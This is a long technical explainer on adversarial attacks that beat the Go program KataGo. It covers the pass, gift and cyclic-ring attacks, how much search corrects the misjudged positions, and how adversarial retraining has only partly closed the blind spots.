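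KataGo's correction can fix an error only after part of the search has reached positions where the error no longer occurs. If all the positions below a misjudged ring have the same wrong value, the original estimates agree with the later averages and there is no difference to apply. The correction also groups positions by the local pattern around the last move, but the safety of a large ring can depend on stones on the far side of the board. Two positions in the same group may therefore differ in whether the ring is alive. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.4 mention a related problem with passes, which leave no local pattern to tell positions apart. KataGo stopped applying the correction after a pass in that version.

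The same version has an experimental evaluation cache, off by default, for people who use KataGo to analyse games. If a user plays out a variation by hand until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, then steps back to an earlier position, the cache makes the search far more likely to solve the problem from there as well. For a cyclic group, a user could play the attack up to the point where KataGo detects the capture, then go back to look for the last defence. The cache doesn't help in this way during a match, because nobody plays out the attack in advance and the game never returns to the position where KataGo could still have defended.

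## When does the policy network keep search from seeing the refutation?

Search can correct a wrong value only by visiting positions where the error disappears, and the policy network largely determines which positions it visits. If several moves in a refutation have low priors, the search may never reach the end of it. The priors matter most when the value head is also wrong, because then the backed-up values don't direct the search toward the neglected moves.

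### How priors share out the visits

If all the moves in a position look equally good, only the second term of the PUCT formula differs between them. The next visit then goes to the move with the highest P/(1 + N), where P is the move's prior and N is its number of visits so far. Each visit lowers that move's ratio, so the ratios stay nearly equal and the visits end up roughly proportional to the priors. Out of 10,000 visits, a move with a prior of 0.05 gets about 500.

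A move that looks slightly worse than the others gets far fewer, because its visits grow only with the square root of the total:

visits ≈ c · P · √(total visits) / (difference in value)

If the same move looks 0.1 worse and c is 1.1, it gets about 55 of the 10,000 visits, or about 550 of a million.

A very small prior can also delay the first visit. KataGo gives an untried move a starting value up to 0.2 below the average of its parent position, and the second term has to make up the difference. Suppose that all the other moves are worth exactly that average. With c = 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.05 gets its first visit after about 40 visits to the parent. A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has to wait for about

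(0.2 / (1.1 × 0.0001))² ≈ 3.3 million

visits. Without the deduction, about 10,000 would be enough.

The second term keeps growing while a move has no visits, so search eventually tries every move with a prior above zero. Search is therefore complete in the limit, meaning that with unlimited visits it would examine every line and find the best move. Wang and colleagues make this point about KataGo and add that no computer could search that much.

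### An eight-move refutation

Suppose that the agent has made a losing move, and that the refutation takes eight more moves, four by the opponent and four replies. The policy network gives each of the opponent's moves a prior of 0.05 and each reply a prior of 0.5. The value head sees no difference between any of the moves until the end. If visits follow the priors, the share that stays on the refutation shrinks like this:

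| Move | Player | Prior | Share of visits that get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opponent | 0.05 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | Agent | 0.5 | 1 in 40 |
| 3 | Opponent | 0.05 | 1 in 800 |
| 4 | Agent | 0.5 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 5 | Opponent | 0.05 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 6 | Agent | 0.5 | 1 in 64,000 |
| 7 | Opponent | 0.05 | 1 in 1.28 million |
| 8 | Agent | 0.5 | 1 in 2.56 million |

About one visit in 2.6 million reaches the end of the eight-move line, even though none of the moves has an extremely low prior. A search of a few hundred visits would try the first move several times.

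This is only an illustration, because priors and values usually change along the way, and small changes have large effects. If the value head recognised the loss after the fourth move, one visit in 1,600 would find it. If the opponent's moves had priors of 0.2, one visit in 10,000 would reach the end. The calculation can also overestimate how often search finds the refutation, because most positions deep in the tree have had only a handful of visits, and a move with a prior of 0.05 usually gets none of them.

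### AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol

A famous early case of a neglected move comes from the March 2016 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. AlphaGo was a predecessor of AlphaZero that had learned partly from human games. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's own account of the match, reports that AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Lee then played move 78, which commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Lee won after 180 moves.

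Google put the chance of move 78 being played at 1 in 10,000. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, on a Go forum, a strong amateur called Uberdude suspected that this figure was the policy network's prior. If so, AlphaGo's search would hardly have looked at the move before Lee played it. IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, as saying that the program "had to start replanning at that point". Silver said that AlphaGo used a simple strategy to manage its time, whereas a human might have stopped to study such a strange move.

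The low prior can't be the whole explanation, though. Once Lee had played move 78, AlphaGo searched from the new position, where that move's prior no longer mattered. It had lost only the analysis it might have carried over from earlier turns. Hassabis wrote on Twitter, in posts reproduced on us-patent.info, that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at around move 87. So AlphaGo missed the danger for about eight moves, even though it was searching positions that included Lee's stone. Either the value network misjudged the positions that followed, or Lee's later moves also had low priors, and these accounts don't show which. Aja Huang, another of the developers, later said that a corrected version kept its advantage after move 78, which suggests that AlphaGo's position was not lost until it replied to that move.

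### How the two heads reinforce each other

In AlphaZero-style training, a wrong value and a low prior can each keep the other from being corrected. Suppose the value head rates a doomed group as safe, and still does after the search tries the first move of the refutation. That move looks no better than the alternatives, so it gets visits only in proportion to its prior. The policy head then trains on these visit shares. If the prior was 0.05 and the move received 5% of the visits, the training target is 0.05 again, so training does not raise the prior.

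If the refuting move looks slightly worse than the alternatives, training lowers its prior. In a position with two moves, suppose the refuting move has a prior of 0.05 and looks 0.1 worse than the other. With 1,000 visits and c = 1.1, it gets about 1.2% of them. If the policy head copied that share exactly, the next search would give the move about 0.2%. KataGo adds random noise to the priors at the root, which works against this decline there but not deeper in the tree.

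The value head depends on the policy in turn, because a training game in which neither side plays the refutation reinforces the wrong value. The agent picks moves in training games in proportion to their visits, so it sometimes plays unlikely ones. But a player who gives each move of a four-move refutation 5% of the visits will play all four only about once in 160,000 attempts. The value head learns little from a game with only the first one or two, and may even learn that the attack fails.

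For most groups, this loop ends without intervention. Many refutations are short enough for the search to reach the end, and common positions come up so often that some games contain the right moves by chance. The loop is a danger mainly when the refutation is long, the position is rare, and the policy and value heads are both wrong about it.

### When the two heads disagree

The policy and value heads can also contradict each other. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, 4 by 4 tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four, and found what they call policy-value misalignment. In one tic-tac-toe position, the policy head picks the winning move while the value head predicts a loss. They trace this to the loss function used in training, which has separate terms for the two heads and nothing that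 requires them to agree. They also found that search hides the problem, since the agent can play optimally with search even when its heads contradict each other.

To measure misalignment, they turn the value head into a policy of its own. It looks one move ahead and gives each move a the probability

π_v(a) = e^v(a) / Σ e^v(b)

where v(a) is the estimated value of the position after move a, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. They then compare this with π, the visit shares from the search, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

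misalignment = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π_v(a))

The result is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. A perfect agent can still score above zero. Suppose one of nine moves wins and the other eight lose, and both the search and the value head are exactly right. The search puts all its probability on the winning move, but the formula for π_v gives that move only 48%, so the misalignment is 0.73. The measure is therefore better for comparing two agents on the same game than for judging one agent alone.

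Their remedy sometimes picks moves in training games from π_v instead of from the search, so that the moves the value head rates highly get tested in play. They combined this with extra training on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped boards, choosing the copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's. Together, the two changes reduced misalignment by up to 76%.

Grupen and colleagues suggest that misalignment and an inconsistent value head may lie behind the failures that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis that presents the same work, makes the stronger claim that the two problems are "at the root of AlphaZero's brittleness". But the 2023 experiments didn't include Go, and KataGo's best-known failures look different. In the attacks below, both heads make the same mistake, so their misalignment would be low, and playing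 the moves the value head rates highest wouldn't bring the refutation into the training games. Disagreement may even be the milder problem, because search can use whichever head is right. For example, a winning move with a high prior gets visits even if the value head underrates it.

### The pass attack

Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited an error that search can expose in two moves. The adversary claims one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win decisively, according to the project's web page *Pass attack*, but it passes too early. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and gets the points for its corner. KataGo gets no points for the areas where the adversary's stones remain.

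The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. If KataGo had really been that far ahead, passing would have been reasonable, so the policy head's output is consistent with the value head's error.

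Critics called the result a technicality because people would remove the dead stones before scoring. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under rules it had trained on. The network also receives the scoring rules as an input. David Wu estimated that the rules used in the matches made up a few percent of KataGo's training data, or as much as 20% counting variants whose differences shouldn't matter here.

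The critics still have a point, because the attack is weak evidence that KataGo incorrectly evaluates which groups are alive. It correctly evaluated the stones as capturable, and its error was about whether it still needed to capture them.

The search can find the mistake just by considering that the opponent might pass too. Two passes end the game, so the rules determine the result instead of the network. If the first visit to KataGo's pass returns 0.99 and the second ends in a loss, the average drops to about zero, well below any move that keeps the lead. Eight visits per move were often too few for this, so an adversary with an exact model of KataGo's search could still win 88% of games. With 32 or more visits, KataGo was no longer exploitable by this adversary. More search by the adversary didn't help either, at least when it modelled KataGo as playing without search.

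### The gift attack

The gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits, depends on a rule that almost never matters. Tseng and colleagues found the attack by continuing to train an early version of the cyclic adversary that hadn't yet learned to attack rings. The whole training used about 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

In this simplified example, KataGo plays O and the adversary plays X. The top row is the edge of the board. X's group continues to the right, where it has exactly one eye, and O surrounds it:

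```
O a O b X X
O O X X X X
O O O O O O
```

X's group is dead as long as O is careful. O could play at a to connect its stones, or play elsewhere and connect only when X threatens something. The gift goes as follows:

1. O plays at b. Together with the O stone between a and b, this makes a pair whose only liberty is a.
2. X plays at a and captures both stones.
3. X's new stone also has just one liberty, the point between a and b. O would like to capture it by playing there, but this would restore the exact position from before step 1, and the positional superko rule forbids it.
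4. O has to play elsewhere. X fills the point between a and b, which leaves b as a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

Some rule sets use situational superko, which forbids a repeated position only if the same player is to move. O could then recapture in step 3, because the position would repeat after three moves, with X to move instead of O. The gift would still gain O nothing.

Wu examined the network's raw outputs in such positions and found that they don't change with the superko setting, although the correct result does. He describes the error as a blind spot of both heads that is only two or three moves deep. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises from ordinary games, where similar shapes come up fairly often but a different order of moves makes them harmless. The choice of superko rule also affects only a tiny fraction of positions. The network's input for forbidden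 moves can't flag the recapture before the gift, because the recapture becomes illegal only after X has captured the two stones.

A game described on the project's page *Positional adversarial training* fits Wu's guess. By move 24, KataGo rated its winning chances at 98%. From move 206 it repeatedly offered gifts, which at first did no harm. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so that another gift there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and a similar one on the left side at move 366. It lost by 10.5 points.

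Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack, also learned to carry out the gift attack by hand. He kept the position free of threats that KataGo could use, because a threat that the attacker has to answer changes the board and makes KataGo's recapture legal. He won against KataGo at 1 visit per move, but several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The players set up the right shapes easily, but KataGo didn't offer the gift. The project's team suspects that at higher visits, the attacker also has to balance the rest of the board so that KataGo rates no other move much higher than the gift, but doesn't spend so many visits on the gift that it finds what follows. The trained adversary has apparently learned to do this at 512 visits, though it too wins less often as KataGo searches more.

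### Why search repairs these errors more easily

Both attacks rely on refutations that end quickly in a position the agent can judge. After two passes, the rules determine the result. After a gift, X's group soon has two ordinary eyes, and the value head was trained on many groups like it. With the priors from the eight-move example, a refutation that ended after the opponent's second move would get one visit in 800. A search of 512 visits could easily miss it, while one of 10,000 would reach it about a dozen times.

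A cyclic group usually takes longer to capture, and each extra pair of moves in the example divides the share of visits by 40. The value head also keeps rating the ring as safe, so a search that gets halfway through the refutation gets no signal to continue. The priors for the opponent's liberty-filling moves may stay low too, because those moves would be pointless if the ring were safe.

The adversaries' training also explains part of the difference. The pass adversary trained only against KataGo without search, and the gift adversary trained against KataGo with at most 512 visits per move. The cyclic adversary trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, so it had far more chance to learn traps that work against deep search. Pelrine's games are a fairer comparison because he attacked the same KataGo network by hand with both methods. He won with the gift attack only when KataGo used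 1 visit per move, but he won with a cyclic attack at 4,096 visits, on his third attempt.

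## How much search does it take to correct a misjudged cyclic group?

The number of visits needed varies widely between positions. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo's strongest 2022 network in whole matches and in single positions where it had made its decisive mistake. In some of the games it lost, the network would have found a winning move with 5,000 visits, but in others it still chose a losing move after a billion. It had never trained against the cyclic attack, so these results show what search can do without such training. Tseng and colleagues found that later networks that had trained on cyclic groups lost less often to new adversaries.

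### Matches at up to ten million visits

In these matches the cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move and modelled KataGo as if it didn't search. The intervals in the table are rough calculations from the number of games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Rough 95% interval | KataGo's search threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% | 1 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–90% | 10 |
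| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–83% | 1,024 |

KataGo clearly does better at a million visits than at 4,096, since those two intervals don't overlap. The drop from 82% to 72% is only five games and could easily be chance. Even at the low end of the last interval, the adversary would win more than half its games against a KataGo that searches ten million positions per move.

The adversary's Elo lead over KataGo shrinks from about 620 points at 4,096 visits to 260 at a million and 160 at ten million, so KataGo gains roughly 135 points for each tenfold increase in visits. It gains much more against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues estimated that an older KataGo network gained 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or about 490 points per tenfold increase.

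If the slower rate continued, KataGo would need around 160 million visits per move to win half its games against this adversary. Extrapolating from only the last two matches gives 450 million. Both figures are very uncertain because two of the three samples have just 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The team ran the two larger searches on parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time. A parallel pass starts before others have returned their values, so less information is available for selecting its path. Ten million parallel passes are therefore less effective than ten million sequential ones, and the last row of the table may understate what that much search can do.

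When the attack works at ten million visits, KataGo loses as heavily as it does at 4,096. The project's page *Cyclic attack* shows eight games played at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

The adversary's win rate also understates how often KataGo gets into a losing position. At a million visits, the adversary won 41 games and had a winning position in five of the nine it lost. KataGo was therefore losing at some point in at least 46 of 50 games, or 92%.

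### KataGo's estimate during a game

When KataGo loses to the adversary, its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until late in the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues call these figures predictions of the value network, but they plot averages for KataGo with 4,096 visits, so the figures probably include the results of the search.

To average over many games, the researchers scored each estimate by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. An estimate that gives the eventual winner a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gives the winner a 1% chance scores 4.6. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's score stayed high for most of the game and came close to its usual level in self-play only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

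The estimate doesn't always collapse in one step. In a game on the project's page *Game analysis*, KataGo played white with 4,096 visits, and its estimate swung back and forth during a ko fight:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the group at move 273 and won by 140.5 points.

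KataGo may really have been able to save its group when its estimate recovered at moves 254 and 268, since a ko fight can change who is winning from one move to the next. If it could not, the swings look like the horizon effect. The search finds the capture when it is close, KataGo delays it by a few moves, and the estimate returns to the network's wrong value because the capture is again too many moves ahead for the search to find. To tell which explanation is right, a strong player would have to work out at which of these moves the group could still live.

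### Why the matches can mislead

KataGo's better results at high visit counts don't prove that search corrects its judgement of rings, because the three alternative explanations from Wang and colleagues may account for part of the improvement.

The adversary's model of KataGo gets worse as KataGo searches more. In a test with a slightly earlier version of the adversary, KataGo used 8,192 visits per move and the adversary simulated varying numbers of them. The adversary's win rate tended to rise as it simulated more visits, although each setting had only 48 games. So at least part of KataGo's improvement with more visits probably comes from weaker attacks rather than better judgement of cyclic groups.

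The adversary may also be facing an opponent too different from those it trained against, since ten million visits is 76 times the 131,072 at which its curriculum stopped. More training against deeper search might restore its win rate. The adversary struggled against opponents that searched for most of its training, but by the end it won almost every game against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The table of match results therefore describes one particular adversary and doesn't show the best that such an attack could achieve.

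Finally, KataGo might form fewer cyclic groups when it searches more, without getting better at judging them. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they dislike mushrooms, even if they are bad at telling which ones are safe.

KataGo didn't win at 1,600 visits by avoiding rings. In the ten games mentioned earlier that the adversary lost, KataGo always formed a ring or came within one stone of forming one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group. A player securing a large lead would naturally make those moves too, so they don't show that KataGo had noticed the danger. There is no similar analysis of the games at ten million visits.

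### Ten positions where KataGo could still have won

Another test is to take a game KataGo lost and rerun its search from the last position where it could still have won. This avoids all three problems, because the cyclic group is already on the board and no adversary has to respond.

The team's Go expert chose ten such positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary, whose curriculum had only reached 256 visits. KataGo had played these games with 1,600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo more visits and recorded which move it ranked first. Moves that only postpone the decision count as inconclusive.

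| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The first row's result was guaranteed because the expert chose positions where KataGo had gone wrong at 1,600 visits. The other rows are evidence that search can correct the error. If ten million visits take an hour, 500,000 take about three minutes, which is practical in a serious game.

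More visits didn't always lead to a better move. In one position KataGo ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000, and a winning one again at 250,000.

The test used only ten positions, so its eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 95%. The sample also wasn't random, because the expert looked for positions with clearly right and clearly wrong moves. This left out the many positions where either side can keep postponing the decision. Those could well be harder for search, because each postponement pushes the capture further away.

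Using the last chance to win as the test probably also favours search, since the capture is closer there than at any earlier chance. KataGo would still have had to follow up correctly after its first move to win the game.

A winning move doesn't prove that KataGo had corrected its estimate, either. For example, a much earlier and weaker KataGo network often escaped one of the adversary's early attacks on large groups. The expert thinks this network was no better at detecting those traps, but played many defensive moves when far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. KataGo's estimates for its previously top-ranked move in the ten positions would be useful, because they should have dropped sharply if search had found the refutation.

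### Longer traps against deeper search

The expert thought that the fully trained adversary's traps against KataGo at ten million visits were better hidden. To check this, Wang and colleagues measured how far each decisive mistake was from the capture:

1. Draw 25 games at random that the earlier adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 25 that the fully trained one won at ten million.
2. In each game, find the last move from which KataGo could still have won.
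3. Count the moves from there to the capture, assuming that the adversary captures as fast as possible.
4. Include moves that KataGo actually played to delay the capture, but not every delaying move it could have played.

The researchers replaced one game that contained an unusually complicated triple ko. The average distance was 6.4 moves in the games at 1,600 visits and 8.4 in those at ten million, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.7. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves. The expert also found the positions from the deeper searches more complex, with more plausible moves.

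The adversary probably learned to set longer traps because shorter ones stopped working as its victims searched more. Its training history supports this. When the expert looked at sample games from different stages of training, successful attacks on KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the mistake and the capture. Earlier versions of the adversary often set shorter traps. Longer ones appeared towards the end of training, when the adversary also began to win consistently against deep search.

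But the two sets of games used different adversaries and different KataGo visit counts, and both include only games the adversary won. Deep search may have defeated the short traps, leaving the long ones in the sample. Wang and colleagues think this effect can't be large, because the adversary still won most of its games at ten million visits.

Selection could explain much of the difference between 8.4 and 6.4 moves. If, in the extreme case, the 28% of games that the adversary lost all involved three-move traps, the average over all its attempts would be 0.72 × 8.4 + 0.28 × 3 = 6.9 moves, not much above 6.4. But the adversary probably lost some of those games through its own mistakes, as it did at a million visits, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

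### Short traps can still need a million visits

The distance was only three moves in six of the 25 games at 1,600 visits, but at least five moves in every game at ten million visits. The team reran KataGo's search in the six three-move traps, which came from different games than the ten positions above.

| Visits | Winning move found in three-move traps | Winning move found in the earlier ten positions |
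|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 4 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 5 of 6 | 8 of 10 |

In the remaining three-move trap, KataGo still chose a losing move at one million visits but found a winning move at 2.5 million and ten million. So all of these traps would have failed against the deepest search used in the matches, which fits the idea that deep search avoids short traps.

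The number of moves to the capture poorly predicts how much search a position needs. Two of the three-move traps took at most 50,000 visits, but another took more than a million. As a group, the three-move traps were no easier than the other ten positions.

Correcting the error may take a lot of search partly because KataGo has to refute many moves. It is usually far ahead on the rest of the board, so while the network rates the ring as safe, almost any move elsewhere looks winning. All of these moves lose to the same capture, but the search has to find it separately after each one. The move that saves the ring may also have a low prior.

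### A billion visits

For their most demanding test, Wang and colleagues randomly chose five games in which the fully trained adversary had beaten KataGo at a million visits. In each game, they again found the last position where KataGo could have won, then had KataGo search that position with a billion visits. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments. At the speed quoted above, a search that large would take over four days for a single move. Wang and colleagues conclude that search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

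Raising KataGo's budget about 300-fold, from 1,600 visits to 500,000, corrected eight of the ten mistakes in the earlier positions, but a thousandfold increase corrected none of the five here. The adversary behind the earlier positions had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits, while the one behind these games had trained against it at up to 131,072. To succeed in training, this second adversary probably needed traps that worked against far more search.

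Five positions are a small sample. Even if a billion-visit search solved 30% of such positions, it would fail on all five about one time in six. The positions also come only from games KataGo lost at a million visits, so they can't be used to estimate how often it would reach such positions if it searched a billion visits from the first move.

### Which errors search repairs

In all these positions the network misjudged a ring, so that alone can't explain why some needed 5,000 visits and others more than a billion. David Wu gave a plausible explanation in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on a Go forum. He was discussing a position in which White can kill a black ring that contains a fairly large eye, but has to start with a move to which KataGo gives a very low prior. White then has to carry out several more steps:

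1. Fill the ring's liberties.
2. Let Black capture three white stones inside the eye, then play back into the middle of the space they leave.
3. Keep filling liberties inside the eye until the ring falls.

The network has to recognise at every step that White can kill the ring. Wu examined two networks that had trained on many rings and judged the later steps correctly. One found the first move after roughly 5,000 visits and the other after roughly 500. Most of those visits came before the search first tried the move, and a few more were then enough to show that it was good. He expected that an older network might give the first move a similarly low prior and also misjudge the position several moves later. If that happened for a few consecutive moves, even ten million visits might not be enough, though he hadn't tested this himself.

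On this account, search corrects the error when a few visits to the right move soon reach a position that the network evaluates correctly. The error persists when the policy and value heads are both wrong for several moves in a row, because the search then finds no reason to spend more visits on the correct line.

How often the search reaches the end of a refutation depends strongly on the priors. In the earlier eight-move example, one visit in 2.6 million reached the end, so a billion visits would get there about 390 times. If the opponent's moves had priors of 0.01 instead of 0.05, only one visit in 1.6 billion would reach it, so a billion visits would probably miss the capture. The example is invented, but it shows that a billion visits can miss an eight-move trap even without extreme priors.

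Differences in the policy network's priors would also explain why the three-move traps differed so much, because three moves with very low priors can take more search to find than six with high priors.

Wu's explanation remains a hypothesis because no one has published the priors and values along the refutations in these positions. *Game analysis* provides the records of all 21 games from the position tests, so someone could test the explanation by playing out each refutation by hand and running the 2022 network after every move. If Wu is right, the positions that needed the most visits should have the longest runs of moves with a low prior and a wrong value.

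Ring positions also differ in many ways. In a comment on the article *Beyond the Board*, Wu mentions the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how large, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and whether there is a ko or a second ring inside the first. He expects any one adversary to find one or two of the network's many errors somewhat arbitrarily and keep exploiting those. Other rings might need much less or much more search than the ones in these tests.

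## Can further training remove the blind spots?

Training on an attack can stop that attack almost completely, but it hasn't stopped new adversaries from winning with slightly different rings. Researchers have tested two such defences. David Wu added ring positions to KataGo's self-play, and Tseng and colleagues put the 2022 network through nine rounds of attack and retraining.

### Self-play games that start from rings

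Self-play produces too few contested rings, so Wu starts some games with the ring already on the board. Beginning in December 2022, hand-written positions modelled on the cyclic adversary's strategy were used to start some of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08% of them. Go players online then found other rings that KataGo misjudged, and adding these raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

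The rest of the training loop stays the same. When the capture is only a few moves away, search is more likely to find it, so the game is more likely to end with the ring captured and give the value head a correct label. The method also takes little compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2024 took about 18,400 GPU-days. If games from ring positions took as much compute as other games, they accounted for only a few dozen of those GPU-days.

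The defence worked against the original adversary, although it took several hundred million training steps. According to the project's page *Early adversarial training*, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) without any search. The 2022 network had lost 97% of its games against it, even with 4,096 visits per move.

The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary against the May 2023 network, continuing its training from its existing weights. The fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000. The second sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%. The adversary still attacked a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

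Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise with two later networks. In this table, each network plays an adversary trained to beat it:

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, no ring training | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
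| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The last column covers an adversary's whole training, including the earlier versions it started from. The original attack's share is 10% here instead of the 14% given earlier because Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate of the 2022 network's training compute than Wang and colleagues did.

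The adversaries differ as well as the networks, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network builds nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games and from the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

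A new adversary then beat the May 2024 network with a bigger, oblong ring. It took 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning, compared with 1,098 for the previous adversary, and was still improving when the team stopped because further training had come to require a lot of compute. It also beat the older December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more often than the adversary trained against that network did. So KataGo had been vulnerable to these bigger rings all along, and the previous adversary hadn't found that weakness.

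Pelrine copied both attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The first took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. In the game he won, described on the page *Positional adversarial training*, he threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring while also filling one of the ring's liberties. Connecting the tail would have lost everything, and KataGo avoided this by playing elsewhere. Pelrine then captured the tail. KataGo could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing part of the group inside. Instead, two turns after its first move elsewhere, it played elsewhere again and lost the ring too. Pelrine's earlier attempts had failed because KataGo defended in time, so he needed a last threat that looked like an ordinary capture. The second attack, with the bigger ring, took him only three attempts, even at 4,096 visits.

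### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Seeding games with known rings protects only against rings that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the search for new ones. They started from the 2022 network and an adversary that could beat it, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the victim until its win rate against a frozen copy of the latest adversary stops improving. It plays 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.
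2. Fine-tune the adversary against a frozen copy of the new victim, until it wins most of its games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its computing budget.

This method needs no hand-designed positions, but it learns less from each game than Wu's method does because every game starts from an empty board.

Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, though few reached 100%. With at least 16 visits, the victims also usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The training window was large enough to keep the games from every previous round, which probably prevented victims from forgetting old attacks while they learned to stop new ones.

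The last adversary still beat the last victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much computation as training the victim. All nine adversaries attacked rings, which varied in size, location and the shape of the group inside. The last adversary tends to use a small diamond of four stones as the inside group. People hardly notice such differences, because the defence is almost always to capture the inside group before the opponent captures the ring.

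The retrained network also became somewhat weaker at ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network beat it in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 Elo. The games against adversaries may not be the only reason, since the team also turned off several features of KataGo's normal self-play to keep the experiment simple.

### Search works better on a retrained network

Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against the final victim without giving them access to the intermediate victims. Both learned ring attacks that work well at 512 visits but hardly at all at 4,096.

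The first adversary started from an early version of the original that didn't yet attack rings. After using about 5% as much computation as the victim, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The page *Iterated adversarial training* describes how it gets KataGo to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. The joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one empty point, the owner plays on the other. Late in the game the adversary threatens to split the joints. KataGo answers each threat by connecting, which uses up one of the ring's liberties. In the example game, KataGo connects at moves 218 and 220. At 222 it makes the fatal mistake instead of capturing one of many adversary stones in atari, and it loses the whole ring at 223.

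The second adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary. It won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It passes for its first few moves, and the team can't fully explain why. KataGo could win immediately as white by passing in reply, but one of its settings stops it from doing so. Changing this setting defeats the adversary, but the team thinks that training with the changed setting would just have produced a different adversary.

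Converting the win rates to Elo shows how much each network gains from a tenfold increase in search. The figures are rough, since most rest on two win rates:

| KataGo network | Opponent | Visits compared | Elo gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older network | Ordinary play | 1,600 to 80,000 | 490 |
| June 2022 | Original cyclic adversary | 4,096 to 10 million | 135 |
| December 2023 | Adversary trained against it | 4,096 to 65,536 | 235 |
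| May 2024 | Adversary trained against it | 4,096 to 65,536 | 125 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 100 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Adversary using bamboo joints | 512 to 4,096 | 890 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Adversary that passes at the start | 512 to 4,096 | 1,020 |

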